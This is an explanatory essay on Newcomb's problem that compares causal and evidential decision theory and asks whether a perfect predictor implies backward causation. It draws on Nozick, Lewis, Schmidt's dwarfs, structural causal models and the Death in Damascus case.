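# Perfect Prediction, Time Loops and Causal Decision Theory

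## What is Newcomb's problem, and how does a causal decision procedure evaluate a choice?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given her beliefs and desires. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before she chooses, a predictor with an excellent record has forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. She knows these rules and how good the predictor is, but not what it forecast. Arbital's article *Newcomb's Problem* calls the predictor Omega, now its common name, and adds that Omega never plays the game with the same person twice.

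| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem around 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician Martin David Kruskal, at a cocktail party. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) reports that Nozick called it "the most consequential party I have attended". Nozick discussed the problem in his dissertation and published it in 1969 as "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* introduced it to a wider public. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (March 1974), Gardner printed Nozick's response to readers' letters, and that response is still one of the clearest short statements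 of the issue.

### Nozick's two arguments

Nozick presented two opposing arguments. The expected-utility argument is based on Omega's record as a predictor. Omega will almost certainly have foreseen the agent's choice, so she will almost certainly get $1,000 if she takes both boxes and $1 million if she takes only the opaque one. She should therefore take only the opaque box.

The dominance argument for two-boxing starts from the fact that Omega has already made its prediction, so the million is either in the opaque box or not. If it is there, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If it is not, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing. One option dominates another when it is better in every possible state of the world, and two-boxing dominates here because it yields $1,000 more in both cases. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a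 version of the argument that it traces to Nozick, in which a friend who wants the agent to do well has seen inside the opaque box. Whatever the friend saw, she would advise taking both boxes. The agent therefore knows what a fully informed adviser would recommend, and it is hard to see why she should do anything else.

In the first 148 letters trying to resolve the paradox, readers favored one box in 89 and both boxes in 37. They proposed some form of cheating in five and called the conditions of the problem impossible or inconsistent in 13. In the other four, they argued that the predictor cannot exist because assuming it does leads to a contradiction.

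Many one-boxers objected that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. In Newcomb's problem they are not, because a full box is much more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing. Nozick had formulated this position in his original essay and rejected it because of cases like the following. A man knows that one of two men is his father. The first died young of a painful hereditary disease, and the second did not carry the gene. According to a well-confirmed theory, anyone who inherits the gene also inherits a tendency toward the scholarly life. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he reasons that becoming an academic would make it likely that he has the gene, so he takes up baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the son's career is evidence about who his father was but has no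 influence on it. Nozick concluded that whether dominance reasoning applies depends on whether the acts influence the states, not on whether they change our estimate of the states.

He cautioned that a clear case cannot by itself decide an unclear one, because whatever makes Newcomb's problem harder might also be a reason to decide it differently. Anyone who relies on the parallel must therefore explain why one case is less clear than the other. Still, two rival theories of choice later developed from the example's distinction between influence and evidence.

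### Evidential and causal expected utility

Both theories direct the agent to the act with the highest expected utility, an average of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by a probability. They differ over the weights. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that she should choose the act whose performance would be the best news in expectation. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that she should choose the act that would cause the best outcome in expectation. In their usual forms, with S ranging over the possible states of the world and u(A, S) for the value of doing A in state S, the formulas are

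EDT: V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A, S)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) · u(A, S)

P(S | A) is the ordinary conditional probability of S given A. P(A □→ S) is the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to do A, then S would obtain". Robert Stalnaker proposed the second formula in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper published and developed the idea in 1978. They introduced the letters V for the value of an act as news and U for its efficacy in attaining the agent's goals.

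The two probabilities correspond to two ways of supposing something, which the textbook illustrates with the hypothesis that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If we add this hypothesis to what we already know, including that nobody used such weapons against the Allies, we infer that something prevented their use, perhaps sabotage. If we instead imagine history departing from its actual course at that point, we conclude that Hitler would probably have used them. EDT uses the first kind of supposition and CDT uses the second.

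For Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability that Omega's prediction is correct, whichever act the agent chooses, and let utility equal money. EDT then gives

V(one-box) = p · 1,000,000 + (1 − p) · 0 = 1,000,000p

V(two-box) = p · 1,000 + (1 − p) · 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

One-boxing has the higher value when 2,000,000p exceeds 1,001,000, or p exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor need only be barely better than a coin toss. At p = 0.95, one-boxing has a value of $950,000 and two-boxing $51,000. The threshold is low because the hidden prize is a thousand times the visible one. If the transparent box held $500,000, p would have to exceed 0.75. Many of the letter writers did this calculation and saw no further problem. Nozick remarked that the exact cutoff depends on the assumption that the agent values each extra dollar equally.

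CDT requires a different number. Let q be the agent's credence (her degree of belief) that the opaque box is full. Her act has no influence on the contents, so the probability that the box would be full if she were to one-box is q, and the probability that it would be full if she were to two-box is also q. Then

U(one-box) = q · 1,000,000 + (1 − q) · 0 = 1,000,000q

U(two-box) = q · 1,001,000 + (1 − q) · 1,000 = 1,000,000q + 1,000

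The difference is $1,000 whatever q is. The predictor's accuracy affects the calculation only through q. Suppose the agent is sure that she will two-box and believes Omega is 95 percent accurate. She then sets q at 0.05 and values one-boxing at $50,000 and two-boxing at $51,000. She takes both boxes even though she expects to go home with little. Nozick insisted on this point against readers who mistakenly thought that two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor. Two-boxers agree that the million is probably missing, but they think that leaving the $1,000 behind would not put it in the box.

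The result is the same if the columns of the payoff table are instead "Omega is right" and "Omega is wrong". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* works through this version. Neither act dominates, because one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or $0 and two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000. Since the prediction is fixed, whether Omega is right depends on what the agent does. The probability that Omega would be right if she one-boxed is the probability that it predicted one-boxing, q, and the probability that it would be right if she two-boxed is 1 − q. With these weights, the causal formula gives the same two totals as before.

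CDT has other formulations. Brian Skyrms separated the factors that the agent can influence from those she cannot, and averaged over the latter. Lewis used dependency hypotheses, each of which specifies in full detail how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts. In *Causal decision theory* (1981), he argued that the rival versions are more alike than they appear. In Newcomb's problem, they all favor taking both boxes.

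### The problem as a short program

A structural causal model provides a way to evaluate the conditional "if she were to one-box, the box would be full." The model is a list of variables, each with a function that sets its value from its direct causes and from background factors outside the model. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed these models, and statisticians now use them widely. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) proposes them as a common language for all of decision theory. He writes each function with the programmer's assignment sign, :=, because causation runs one way, from the right-hand side to the left. In the model's diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first appears in the function for the second.

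The LessWrong post *Decision theory* gives an example in which the season affects whether a day is sunny, and the sunshine and the day of the week together affect how many people go to the beach. To find out whether more people would have gone last Wednesday had it been sunny, we set the sunshine variable to "sunny", disregard whatever normally determines it, leave the day at Wednesday, and compute the number of beachgoers. We do not conclude that it would have been summer, because an intervention, written do(A = a), replaces the assignment for one variable with a fixed value and leaves all the others unchanged. EDT ranks acts by the expected utility given that A = a, and CDT by the expected utility under do(A = a).

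In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor called Omega examines the agent beforehand, say by scanning her brain the previous night, and the state it finds also leads to her choice the next day. Her prior state is therefore a common cause of the prediction and the choice.

```
1  S := her state last night ("one" or "two")
2  E := whether Omega errs ("yes" with probability 1 − p)
3  Y := S if E = "no", the opposite of S if E = "yes"
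4  B := $1,000,000 if Y = "one", $0 if Y = "two"
5  A := S
6  W := B if A = "one", B + $1,000 if A = "two"
```

Y is the prediction, B is the contents of the opaque box, A is the act and W is the agent's winnings. Without intervention, the program reproduces the familiar statistics. For example, if the agent's state is "two" and Omega does not err, the prediction is "two", the box is empty, and she takes both boxes and wins $1,000.

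To evaluate one-boxing causally, we replace line 5 with A := "one" and run the program from the top. For two-boxing, we replace it with A := "two" and run the program again. This is a forward simulation, in which we set the act and then work out its effects in order. The agent does not know her own prior state with certainty, so she has to run both edited programs for each value of S. Here are the four runs in which Omega makes no error.

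| Line | S = "one", do(one-box) | S = "one", do(two-box) | S = "two", do(one-box) | S = "two", do(two-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: state S | one | one | two | two |
| 2: error E | no | no | no | no |
| 3: prediction Y | one | one | two | two |
| 4: opaque box B | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 5: act A (replaced) | one | two | one | two |
| 6: winnings W | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

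For a given prior state, lines 1 to 4 are the same under both interventions. Line 5 differs, and this changes line 6, always by $1,000 in favor of two-boxing. The runs in which Omega errs follow the same pattern with the box contents swapped.

The program also shows how the evidential figures arise. Suppose there are 1,000 agents, half of them in each state, and p = 0.95. Of the 500 in state "one", 475 find a full box and 25 an empty one. Of the 500 in state "two", 475 find an empty box and 25 a full one. A follower of EDT leaves the program as it is and compares the two groups: those who one-boxed averaged $950,000 and those who two-boxed $51,000. A follower of CDT edits line 5 for all 1,000 agents and compares how the same agents do under each act. Since 500 of them have a full box either way, the average is $500,000 if everyone one-boxes and $501,000 if everyone two-boxes.

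### Why the prediction does not change

The prediction stays the same under the intervention because A does not appear in line 3 or in any line that line 3 depends on. In the diagram, no arrow runs from act to prediction. Sjölander also leaves this arrow out of his own, more elaborate model because the prediction comes before the act, which he thinks makes such an influence logically impossible. We return later to whether that holds in every version of the story, and to what happens to the program if the arrow does run backward. The correlation between A and Y in the unedited program comes wholly from S, so overwriting line 5 removes it by cutting the link between S and A.

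Some defenders of EDT have used the common cause to argue that their theory also favors taking two boxes. Ellery Eells held that a rational agent's beliefs and desires produce both her choice and the prediction, and that she can know them by introspection. Once she knows this common cause, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. We can check this in the program by allowing line 5 a small chance of a slip, so that either act is possible in either state. Among agents in state "one", the box is full with probability p whether they one-box or two-box, so the evidential formula values two-boxing $1,000 more. This argument works only if the agent knows her own S. Paul Horwich objected that she may know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce her choice, in which case her choice can still be evidence about the prediction.

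The philosophical counterpart of overwriting line 5 is a rule about counterfactuals that goes back to Lewis. *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time* (Pruss, 2003) explains that a backtracking counterfactual has the form "if A were to happen, then B would happen", where B is earlier than A. "If I were to one-box, Omega would have predicted it" is an example. Lewis (1979) granted that counterfactuals are vague and that context settles how we read them. We can say that if Caesar had been in command in Korea, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults, but not both together. Ordinarily, though, we read counterfactuals so that later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse, and on that reading backtracking arguments are mistaken. The reference article *Causal decision theories* illustrates the resulting procedure with Lee Harvey Oswald's decision to shoot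 Kennedy. The procedure keeps the world as it was up to the decision, changes the decision without changing any other fact about the past, and runs the world's mechanisms forward from there.

Lewis wanted to derive the asymmetry between past and future from an analysis of counterfactuals, not just state it as a rule. Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that in many ordinary cases the asymmetry does not follow from the analysis, because of how thermodynamically irreversible processes behave. This is a serious objection to the analysis, but it does less harm to the program, because the programmer writes the direction of causation into each line by hand. Lewis also said that the ordinary reading makes dependence asymmetric "except perhaps in cases of time travel or the like", a reservation that matters a good deal for perfect predictors.

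The argument so far has not required Omega to be perfect. If p is set to 1, line 2 never produces an error, and every run of the unedited program ends with either $1,000,000 or $1,000. The edited programs, however, still produce all four columns of the table above, and in the two middle columns the prediction and the act disagree. For an agent in state "one", the causal comparison is between $1,000,000, which she can get, and $1,001,000, which no one who faces this Omega ever gets. For an agent in state "two", it is between $1,000 and the $0 she would get by taking only the empty box, an outcome that also never occurs. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) presents its diagnosis of CDT under the heading "Impossible Interventions". Howard Sobel, by contrast, argued that making the prediction certain does not change the character of the problem, since the one-boxer gets her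 million but would still have done better with both boxes. But if Omega is always right, the world in which she would have done better seems unable to occur, and in each prior state the $1,000 advantage of two-boxing comes from a comparison with such a world.

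## Does a perfect prediction have to come from the future?

If Omega never errs, its prediction always matches a choice the agent has yet to make. This could be because the choice causes the prediction, which would mean that the future influences the past. Whether it does depends on how Omega works, which the usual story doesn't specify.

### Four ways of being right

The night before, Omega might measure the agent's state and everything around her that could affect her, then calculate from the laws of nature what she will do, as an astronomer calculates the date of an eclipse. This is the brain-scanning Omega of the program above with the error rate set to zero. Such a predictor is infallible only if the state it measures completely determines her choice.

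Omega might instead run a copy of the agent's reasoning, give the copy the problem description that she will later receive, and record the copy's choice as its prediction. Alignment Forum's *Perfect Predictor* describes a version where the agent is a computer program and Omega has the program's source code and future input. A machine error or a hacker could still make the prediction wrong, so this Omega is only very nearly perfect. Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that nearly perfect prediction is possible only by simulating the agent's thoughts.

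A third possibility is that Omega receives a signal from the later choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* discusses a possible carrier that physicists have considered, hypothetical faster-than-light particles called tachyons. A tachyon that moves forward in time for some observers would move backward for others, so it seemed that anyone who could signal with tachyons could communicate with the past. An Omega with a tachyon receiver would not need to know anything about the agent's brain.

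Finally, the storyteller may stipulate that Omega is right without giving a mechanism. Prediction and choice then match because the rules of the story require it.

In the table, as in the earlier program, S is the agent's prior state, Y is the prediction and A is the act. K is the copy's choice. In every row, Y determines the contents of the box. In the last column, the agent is in state "two" and would take both boxes if left alone, but her act is overwritten with "one".

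| How Omega gets its prediction | Causal arrows | Backward arrow? | Prediction after we overwrite the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates from her earlier state | Y ← S → A | No | "two" |
| Runs a copy of her reasoning | Y ← K ← S → A | No | "two" |
| Receives a signal from her choice | S → A → Y | Yes, from A to Y | "one" |
| Is right by stipulation | Y = A, no arrows given | Left open | Left open |

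Omega's record cannot tell us which row we are in. Suppose 1,000 agents play, half of them in each state. All four Omegas predict one-boxing for the 500 who one-box and two-boxing for the 500 who two-box. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, point out that the joint probability of a choice y and a prediction g can be factored in two ways:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) · P(y) = P(y | g) · P(g)

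Here both products come to 1 × ½ for each matching pair and to 0 for each mismatch. The left-hand factoring suggests an arrow from choice to prediction and the right-hand one an arrow from prediction to choice, but the numbers are the same. (Wolpert and Benford go on to argue that Newcomb's problem is underspecified because it does not say which factoring applies.)

### Evidence, joint determination and causation

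Three relations between the choice and the prediction are easy to confuse. One is the evidential relation used in EDT's calculation. The choice is evidence about the prediction if learning the choice changes the probability of the prediction.

If an earlier fact fixes both the choice and the prediction, anyone who learns of one can be certain of the other, although neither caused the other. For example, two copies of a newspaper printed from the same faulty plate have the same misprint. A reader who sees the misprint in her copy knows that her neighbor's copy has it too, but correcting hers with a pen doesn't change her neighbor's.

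The choice causes the prediction if intervening on the choice would change the prediction. The last column of the table shows the result of this test for each Omega. Intervening on the choice would not change the prediction of a calculating or copying Omega, even an infallible one, so a perfect correlation between an earlier and a later event does not require backward causation.

A predictor's accuracy does not determine the direction of causation. Raising the accuracy of an Omega that predicts by calculation from 95 to 100 percent makes the agent's choice stronger evidence about the prediction, but does not make the choice a cause of the prediction. A tachyon receiver that garbled one signal in ten would be right only 90 percent of the time, but the later choice would still causally influence the earlier prediction.

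### The time-machine argument

Wolpert and Benford report that some philosophers think a perfect predictor implies a time machine, because if future events perfectly determine predictions made now, then the future causes the past. Around the time Newcomb devised his problem, he co-wrote a paper on time machines that use tachyons, which concluded that no reinterpretation of such a machine would remove its paradoxes. Benford, who worked with Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb did not insist on a perfect predictor, and Wolpert and Benford suggest that he may have wanted to avoid paradoxes of time.

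Some people on internet forums make the argument more bluntly. They call the set-up a causality loop because Omega acts on a decision that the agent will make later, and she can take Omega's action as given when she makes it. One version holds that any accuracy better than a coin toss breaks causality. Others reply that someone might predict people's choices with, say, 90 percent accuracy by reading what they had written about Newcomb's problem, without any information from the future.

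The time-machine argument depends on reading "determine" as "cause". When Omega calculates its prediction, the choice determines the prediction only in the sense that we can infer the prediction from the choice. We can also infer the choice from the prediction, yet few people conclude that the prediction makes the agent choose as she does. The argument does hold if Omega receives a signal from the future, but that case already includes backward influence by stipulation.

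A signal from the future creates a causal loop only if the prediction also influences the choice. In the standard game, the agent cannot see into the opaque box, so the prediction affects only the box's contents and her winnings.

### What Nozick ruled out

In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), Nozick asks the reader to imagine a being whose prediction is "almost certainly" correct. As Neal notes, Nozick says explicitly in the essay that he will not consider influence backward in time. Wolpert and Benford think he excluded backward causation by requiring high accuracy rather than certainty, but that requirement would not exclude it, since a slightly unreliable tachyon receiver is also highly accurate.

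Nozick also considered a predictor who does look into the future, in a passage quoted in Craig's *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987). He said that such a predictor is no more likely to be wrong than a bystander watching the agent choose, and that in this case "there is no problem" and the agent should take only the opaque box. Leslie (1991) likewise holds that no paradox would remain if the agent knew that one-boxing caused the earlier prediction and, through it, the million. In the New Statesman (2025), a columnist who had talked with the philosopher Huw Price argues that quantum mechanics requires, or at least allows, backward causation, and that if so the paradox dissolves. But the paradox dissolves only if this agent's choice influences this predictor's forecast, and backward causation among particles would not guarantee that.

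Nozick's argument for taking both boxes depends on the choice having no influence on what is in the box, whatever the order of events. He imagined a variant in which the being makes its prediction, the agent chooses, and someone then puts the money in the box, following the earlier prediction. The choice now comes before the money is placed but still has no influence on the contents, so his argument is unaffected.

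Craig, who takes the predictor to be God, argues that even foreseeing the choice does not require backward causation. If a woman will take only the opaque box tomorrow, the proposition that she will do so is already true today, and it is true because of what she will do. Craig calls this relation semantic, not causal, since her act makes the proposition true without sending anything into the past. God knows this proposition because he knows every true proposition. A physical Omega would have trouble getting from truth to knowledge, because a proposition can be true without anyone having access to it, and Omega has to learn which proposition is true before it can fill the box. Craig treats knowledge of all truths as a divine attribute, which in effect stipulates that the predictor is right.

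### Schmidt's dwarfs

*Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation* (Schmidt 1998) gives the fullest defense of a backward-causal reading, but its predictors receive nothing from the future. They are "the dwarfs", beings far smaller than any particle human physicists can detect, who live in a deterministic universe with classical physics. For decades they have recorded the motion of all the larger particles on earth, and can calculate what people will do up to 24 hours ahead. On her birthday, a philosopher finds a £1,000 cheque on her kitchen table beside a box that looks empty. The box contains a cheque too small to see, which the dwarfs have made out for £1,000,000 if they predicted that she would leave the £1,000, and for £0 if they predicted that she would take it. She has one minute to decide.

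Schmidt concedes that no matter or energy travels into the past in this story, and that an earlier configuration of particles causes both the prediction and the choice. But he does not think a common cause rules out backward causation. In a deterministic universe, the complete state of the world at any earlier time is a common cause of any two later events. If a common cause showed that one event did not cause the other, no event would ever cause a later one.

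That is a good objection to relying on a common cause alone, but it does not defeat the test of overwriting the act. The state of the world a century ago fixed both that someone would strike a match today and that a fire would follow. Yet if we imagine the match wet, no fire starts, so striking the match is a cause of the fire. By contrast, if we imagine the philosopher's hand taking the £1,000 and leave yesterday's particles alone, the tiny cheque stays the same.

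Schmidt argues for backward causation from how we ordinarily use the word "cause". The philosopher leaves the £1,000 so that the dwarfs will have written the larger sum, and we normally count a means to something as a cause of it. Schmidt also argues from responsibility. Suppose that tiny robots replace the dwarfs as predictors and kill a dwarf whenever they predict that the player will take the £1,000. A player who knows this takes the money anyway. Schmidt expects a court to convict him of the killing, although the dwarf died the day before, and thinks that people in such a world would come to say that his greed caused the death. A dwarf technician might prefer to describe the events in terms of particles. Schmidt concludes that whether there is backward causation depends on one's purposes, that for ordinary human purposes there is, and that the player should leave the £1,000.

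Neither argument would persuade a two-boxer. Two-boxers dispute that leaving the £1,000 is a means to the million. The son who takes up baseball in Nozick's example also thinks he has found a means to an end. Schmidt himself mentions a reply to the court argument, that the player could be responsible for the death without having caused it. The dwarfs' advice is also awkward for Schmidt. Before making their prediction, they tell the philosopher that she should leave the £1,000, and add that advice would be futile afterward. Advice given beforehand can change her, and through her the prediction, entirely by forward causation. Neal finds no backward causation in the story, in what he takes to be the ordinary sense of the term.

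Schmidt shows that his kind of backward influence cannot form a loop. A human choice can influence a prediction the dwarfs made at most 24 hours earlier. The dwarfs must nudge billions of particles to produce any effect that humans could notice, and such effects take at least 24 hours and one minute to develop. An influence that goes back to the dwarfs and returns to the human world therefore arrives at least a minute after it set out. For the same reason, the dwarfs cannot tell the philosopher what is on the cheque in time for her to use the information.

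He admits that he has not fully proved that such dwarfs are physically possible, and that physicists usually interpret quantum theory as indeterministic. Still, if the story is coherent, it counts against the time-machine argument, because the dwarfs never err and get all their information from the past.

### Different pasts without backward causation

Many people suspect that one-boxing commits you to backward causation, whatever Omega's mechanism, because one-boxers reason "if I took both boxes, Omega would have predicted it." In *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*, the decision theory writer Chris Leong argues that only one course of events is actual and that we construct the alternatives to think about choices, so we don't have to give them all the same past. If we change only the act and project forward, we get an agent who is the kind of person to go left until the last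 moment, then magically goes right. This breaks the laws of nature in a deterministic world, so Leong adjusts the past to fit the new act.

This involves reasoning backward from the act to its causes when we build the alternative, but within the alternative, causes still precede effects. Leong compares two complete histories, neither of which contains a signal from the future. In one, an agent with a one-boxing disposition finds a million, and in the other, an agent with a two-boxing disposition finds an empty box.

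Ordinary speech supports him up to a point. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of someone obsessive about sleeping a full eight hours, who went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. He says that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. We may well agree, and nobody takes him to mean that getting up early would cause him to go to bed earlier the night before. So a backtracking counterfactual can be true without backward causation.

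It is harder to show that such counterfactuals should guide a choice. Leong admits that he has no complete theory of counterfactuals. Craig recounts a dispute on this point between Terence Horgan and Ellery Eells. Horgan proposed that, in Newcomb's problem, we should treat the alternatives in which the predictor is still accurate as closest to the actual world, even if their pasts differ slightly, because the agent is virtually certain that the predictor is right in the actual world. Eells objected that this assumes the backtracking reading it is meant to support. He proposed instead that an alternative may differ from the actual world only in ways that the changed act causes. Under this rule, the prediction could differ only if the act caused it, so one-boxing would require backward causation after all. Horgan saw no reason to accept the rule, but he eventually called the debate a "hopeless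 stalemate".

Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, reports the common view that one-boxing is rational if the prediction depends counterfactually on the choice, and two-boxing is rational if it does not. John Martin Fischer rejected this view. He held that a two-boxer could accept the backtracking counterfactuals and still take both boxes because doing so dominates. Carlson argues that Fischer's defense of this position fails.

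### Mackie on the possible mechanisms

J. L. Mackie's *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (1977) had already considered how different mechanisms bear on the choice. Mackie holds that it matters whether the contents of the box depend causally on the choice, not whether they depend on it probabilistically. If causation runs backward from the choice to the prediction and then forward to the box, the player is right to take one box. Mackie regarded backward causation as an extravagant assumption. Schmidt complains that Mackie gave no argument against it and merely asserted that the player cannot affect what is in the box.

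Mackie treated the case in which the player's existing character fixes the choice differently. According to Neal, he called the question of what to do "idle" there, and softened this where character leaves some room and the seer is therefore less than perfect. (His overall verdict was that no conceivable situation fits everything the problem seems to specify.)

A perfect calculating Omega falls under this second case, but calling the choice "idle" seems too strong. Leong describes a student who reasons that, in a deterministic universe, the result of Friday's exam is already fixed, so she may as well go to the beach. She wrongly treats the result as fixed whatever she does, when her decision whether to study is part of what fixes it. If determinism made the Newcomb choice idle, it would make every choice in a deterministic world idle, including hers. An agent whose character settles what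 she will do still has to work out what that is by deliberating.

"Time loop" is therefore a poor name for most versions of Newcomb's problem. At most, it describes an Omega that receives signals from the future, and only when the prediction also affects the choice. For calculating and copying Omegas, a forward simulation can run in order, because each line of the program uses only values that earlier lines have computed. The difficulty is that overwriting the act can make it disagree with the prediction of an Omega that is never wrong. With a signal from the future, line 3 of the program becomes Y := A, and a computer working from the top reaches it before line 5 has given A a value. That problem would arise even if the signal were often wrong. If we stipulate only that Omega is right, we have no program to run until we decide which way the causal arrows point.

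## What goes wrong when the simulation meets a predictor that cannot err?

Suppose the Omega that calculates the agent's choice from her earlier state and surroundings has an accuracy of exactly 1. The forward simulation still returns a value for each act. The two values are odd, but this shows only in the worlds they average over.

### The terms with probability zero

Suppose the agent has no idea whether she will take one box or both, so her credence q that the opaque box is full is 0.5. CDT's two averages then have the following components.

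| Act | Opaque box | Payoff | Weight in CDT's average | Contribution | Probability in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | full | $1,000,000 | 0.5 | $500,000 | 0.5 |
| One-box | empty | $0 | 0.5 | $0 | 0 |
| Two-box | full | $1,001,000 | 0.5 | $500,500 | 0 |
| Two-box | empty | $1,000 | 0.5 | $500 | 0.5 |

One-boxing has an expected value of $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, but the agents who play against this Omega leave with either $1,000,000 or $1,000. Of the $501,000, $500,500 comes from the case where the agent takes both boxes and finds the million, which has a probability of zero in this problem. The value of one-boxing is only half of $1,000,000 because the calculation includes the case where she takes only the opaque box and finds it empty, which also has a probability of zero.

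Changing q moves this weight between the two acts but doesn't remove it. The zero-probability world has weight 1 − q in the average for one-boxing and q in the average for two-boxing, so the two weights always add up to 1. If an agent is certain what she will do, she values that act correctly but values the other entirely by a world that never occurs.

If we delete the two zero-probability rows and give full weight to the row that remains for each act, we get $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, which are EDT's values at p = 1. With a perfect Omega, the dispute between the two theories is therefore about whether the deleted rows belong in the calculation.

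### Impossible interventions

Yudkowsky and Soares think they do not. They imagine a follower of CDT called Carl, who has taken both boxes from a perfect predictor and is walking away with $1,000. Someone asks him what would have happened if he had taken only the opaque box. Carl imagines a different act and the same empty box, and answers that he would have left with nothing. He is glad he took both. Yet if he had been an agent who predictably takes one box, the million would have been there. Carl knows that the predictor is perfect, and his answer still describes it making a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares trace CDT's losses to such impossible interventions. (In their own functional decision theory, the prediction varies along with the choice.)

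A causalist can reply that an intervention is meant to break the usual link between an act and its causes, so a mismatch between the act and the prediction is to be expected in the hypothetical world. If we ask whether pushing a perfectly accurate barometer's needle up to "fair" would bring good weather, we imagine moving the needle while the air pressure stays the same. We therefore imagine a flawless barometer with a false reading, but this involves no mistake about barometers. Similarly, Carl's answer does not imply that Omega makes mistakes, because the false prediction follows from the instruction to vary the act alone.

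The philosopher Arif Ahmed attacks causal decision theory in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, but he describes this part of it in much the same way. For a causalist, the worlds open to a free agent are those that would be actual if she acted differently from how she will in fact act, even when she is certain that none of them is actual.

The comparison with the barometer has a weakness. People can move the needle, so a false reading could occur, but nothing can interfere with the agent's choice in that way. This Omega has already taken into account anything that might make her choose differently, such as a sudden doubt or a word from a friend.

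Yudkowsky and Soares object that CDT imagines the wrong impossible world by discarding what the agent knows about the predictor. They cannot object merely to its imagining an impossible world, because they admit that their own theory does the same. A deterministic agent can perform only one act, and a mathematical function has only one output for a given input, so anyone who compares options in a deterministic world has to imagine something that cannot happen. They support their objection with a case in which more than $1,000 is at stake.

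The case is Death in Damascus, a story that Gibbard and Harper made popular among decision theorists. Death predicts perfectly where people will be tomorrow and writes the place in his appointment book. An agent who has met him in Damascus can stay there, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000. She dies if she is where the book says, and she values survival at $1,000,000. Since Death will be wherever she goes, she should stay and save the $1,000. CDT does not give this advice. If d is her credence that the book says Damascus, then

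U(stay) = (1 − d) · 1,000,000

U(flee) = d · 1,000,000 − 1,000

If she expects to stay, she also expects Death in Damascus, so d is close to 1 and fleeing looks far better. Once she expects to flee, d falls toward 0 and staying looks better. The two values are equal only at d = 0.5005, where each is $499,500. James Joyce, who defends CDT, endorses a procedure that brings her to this point. She is then indifferent between the two cities and picks one by some arbitrary method, which Death can also predict.

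Someone offers her, for $1, a coin whose tosses even Death cannot predict. If she lets the coin decide, she has a 50 percent chance of escaping. CDT values this at half of $1,000,000 minus half of $1,000, or $499,500, the same value it already gives to staying or fleeing without the coin. So she refuses to pay the dollar and is certain to die. She knows that without the coin Death will be wherever she goes, but she ranks her options by hypothetical worlds in which his location does not depend on hers.

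Gibbard and Harper think the wavering comes from the man's predicament. Any reason he has to believe that he will go to Aleppo is a reason to believe that he would live longer in Damascus, and vice versa. That may excuse his wavering, but not his refusal of the coin. The impossible worlds make a hopeless option look as good as an even chance of survival. A strictly deterministic world contains no such coin, so the offer changes the story a little.

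In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends two-boxing whatever the agent comes to believe about her own choice, because its calculation always puts two-boxing $1,000 ahead. Howard Sobel, who wrote *Infallible predictors* (1988), distinguished such cases from those in which CDT's advice changes with the agent's beliefs about her choice. *Critical Notice of Jordan Howard Sobel Puzzles for the Will*, by Fischer, summarizes a later book in which Sobel discusses agents who are sure, or nearly sure, that someone has already predicted whatever they will do. Sobel finds no rational choice in one such case, the Samarra Problem, because no choice would survive the agent's reflection on it, but he does find one in Newcomb's problem. Death in Damascus therefore shows that CDT's use of impossible worlds can lead an agent to choose very badly, but a two-boxer can still deny that this happens in Newcomb's problem.

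### Infallible or merely never wrong

How well the barometer reply works depends on whether "perfect" means that the predictor is infallible, so that it could not have erred, or only that it never does err. Suppose someone throws a die once, gets a six and then destroys the die. Every throw of that die came up six, yet it could have come up otherwise. Similarly, a flawless record does not prove that a predictor could not have erred, even if the record covers every prediction it ever makes.

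According to *Two-boxing is irrational*, Gibbard and Harper called a predictor "infallible" if it in fact always predicts correctly, and they thought that such a predictor would still have been wrong if the agent had done something else. If an agent is going to two-box, then on their view "if I were to two-box, Omega would have predicted it" is true. "If I were to one-box, Omega would have predicted it" is false, because Omega has in fact predicted two-boxing and her act would not change that. *Two-boxing is irrational* doubts that English speakers use such sentences this way, but allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate that the conditional in their formula works like this. Stipulating what the formula calculates gives us no reason to act on the result.

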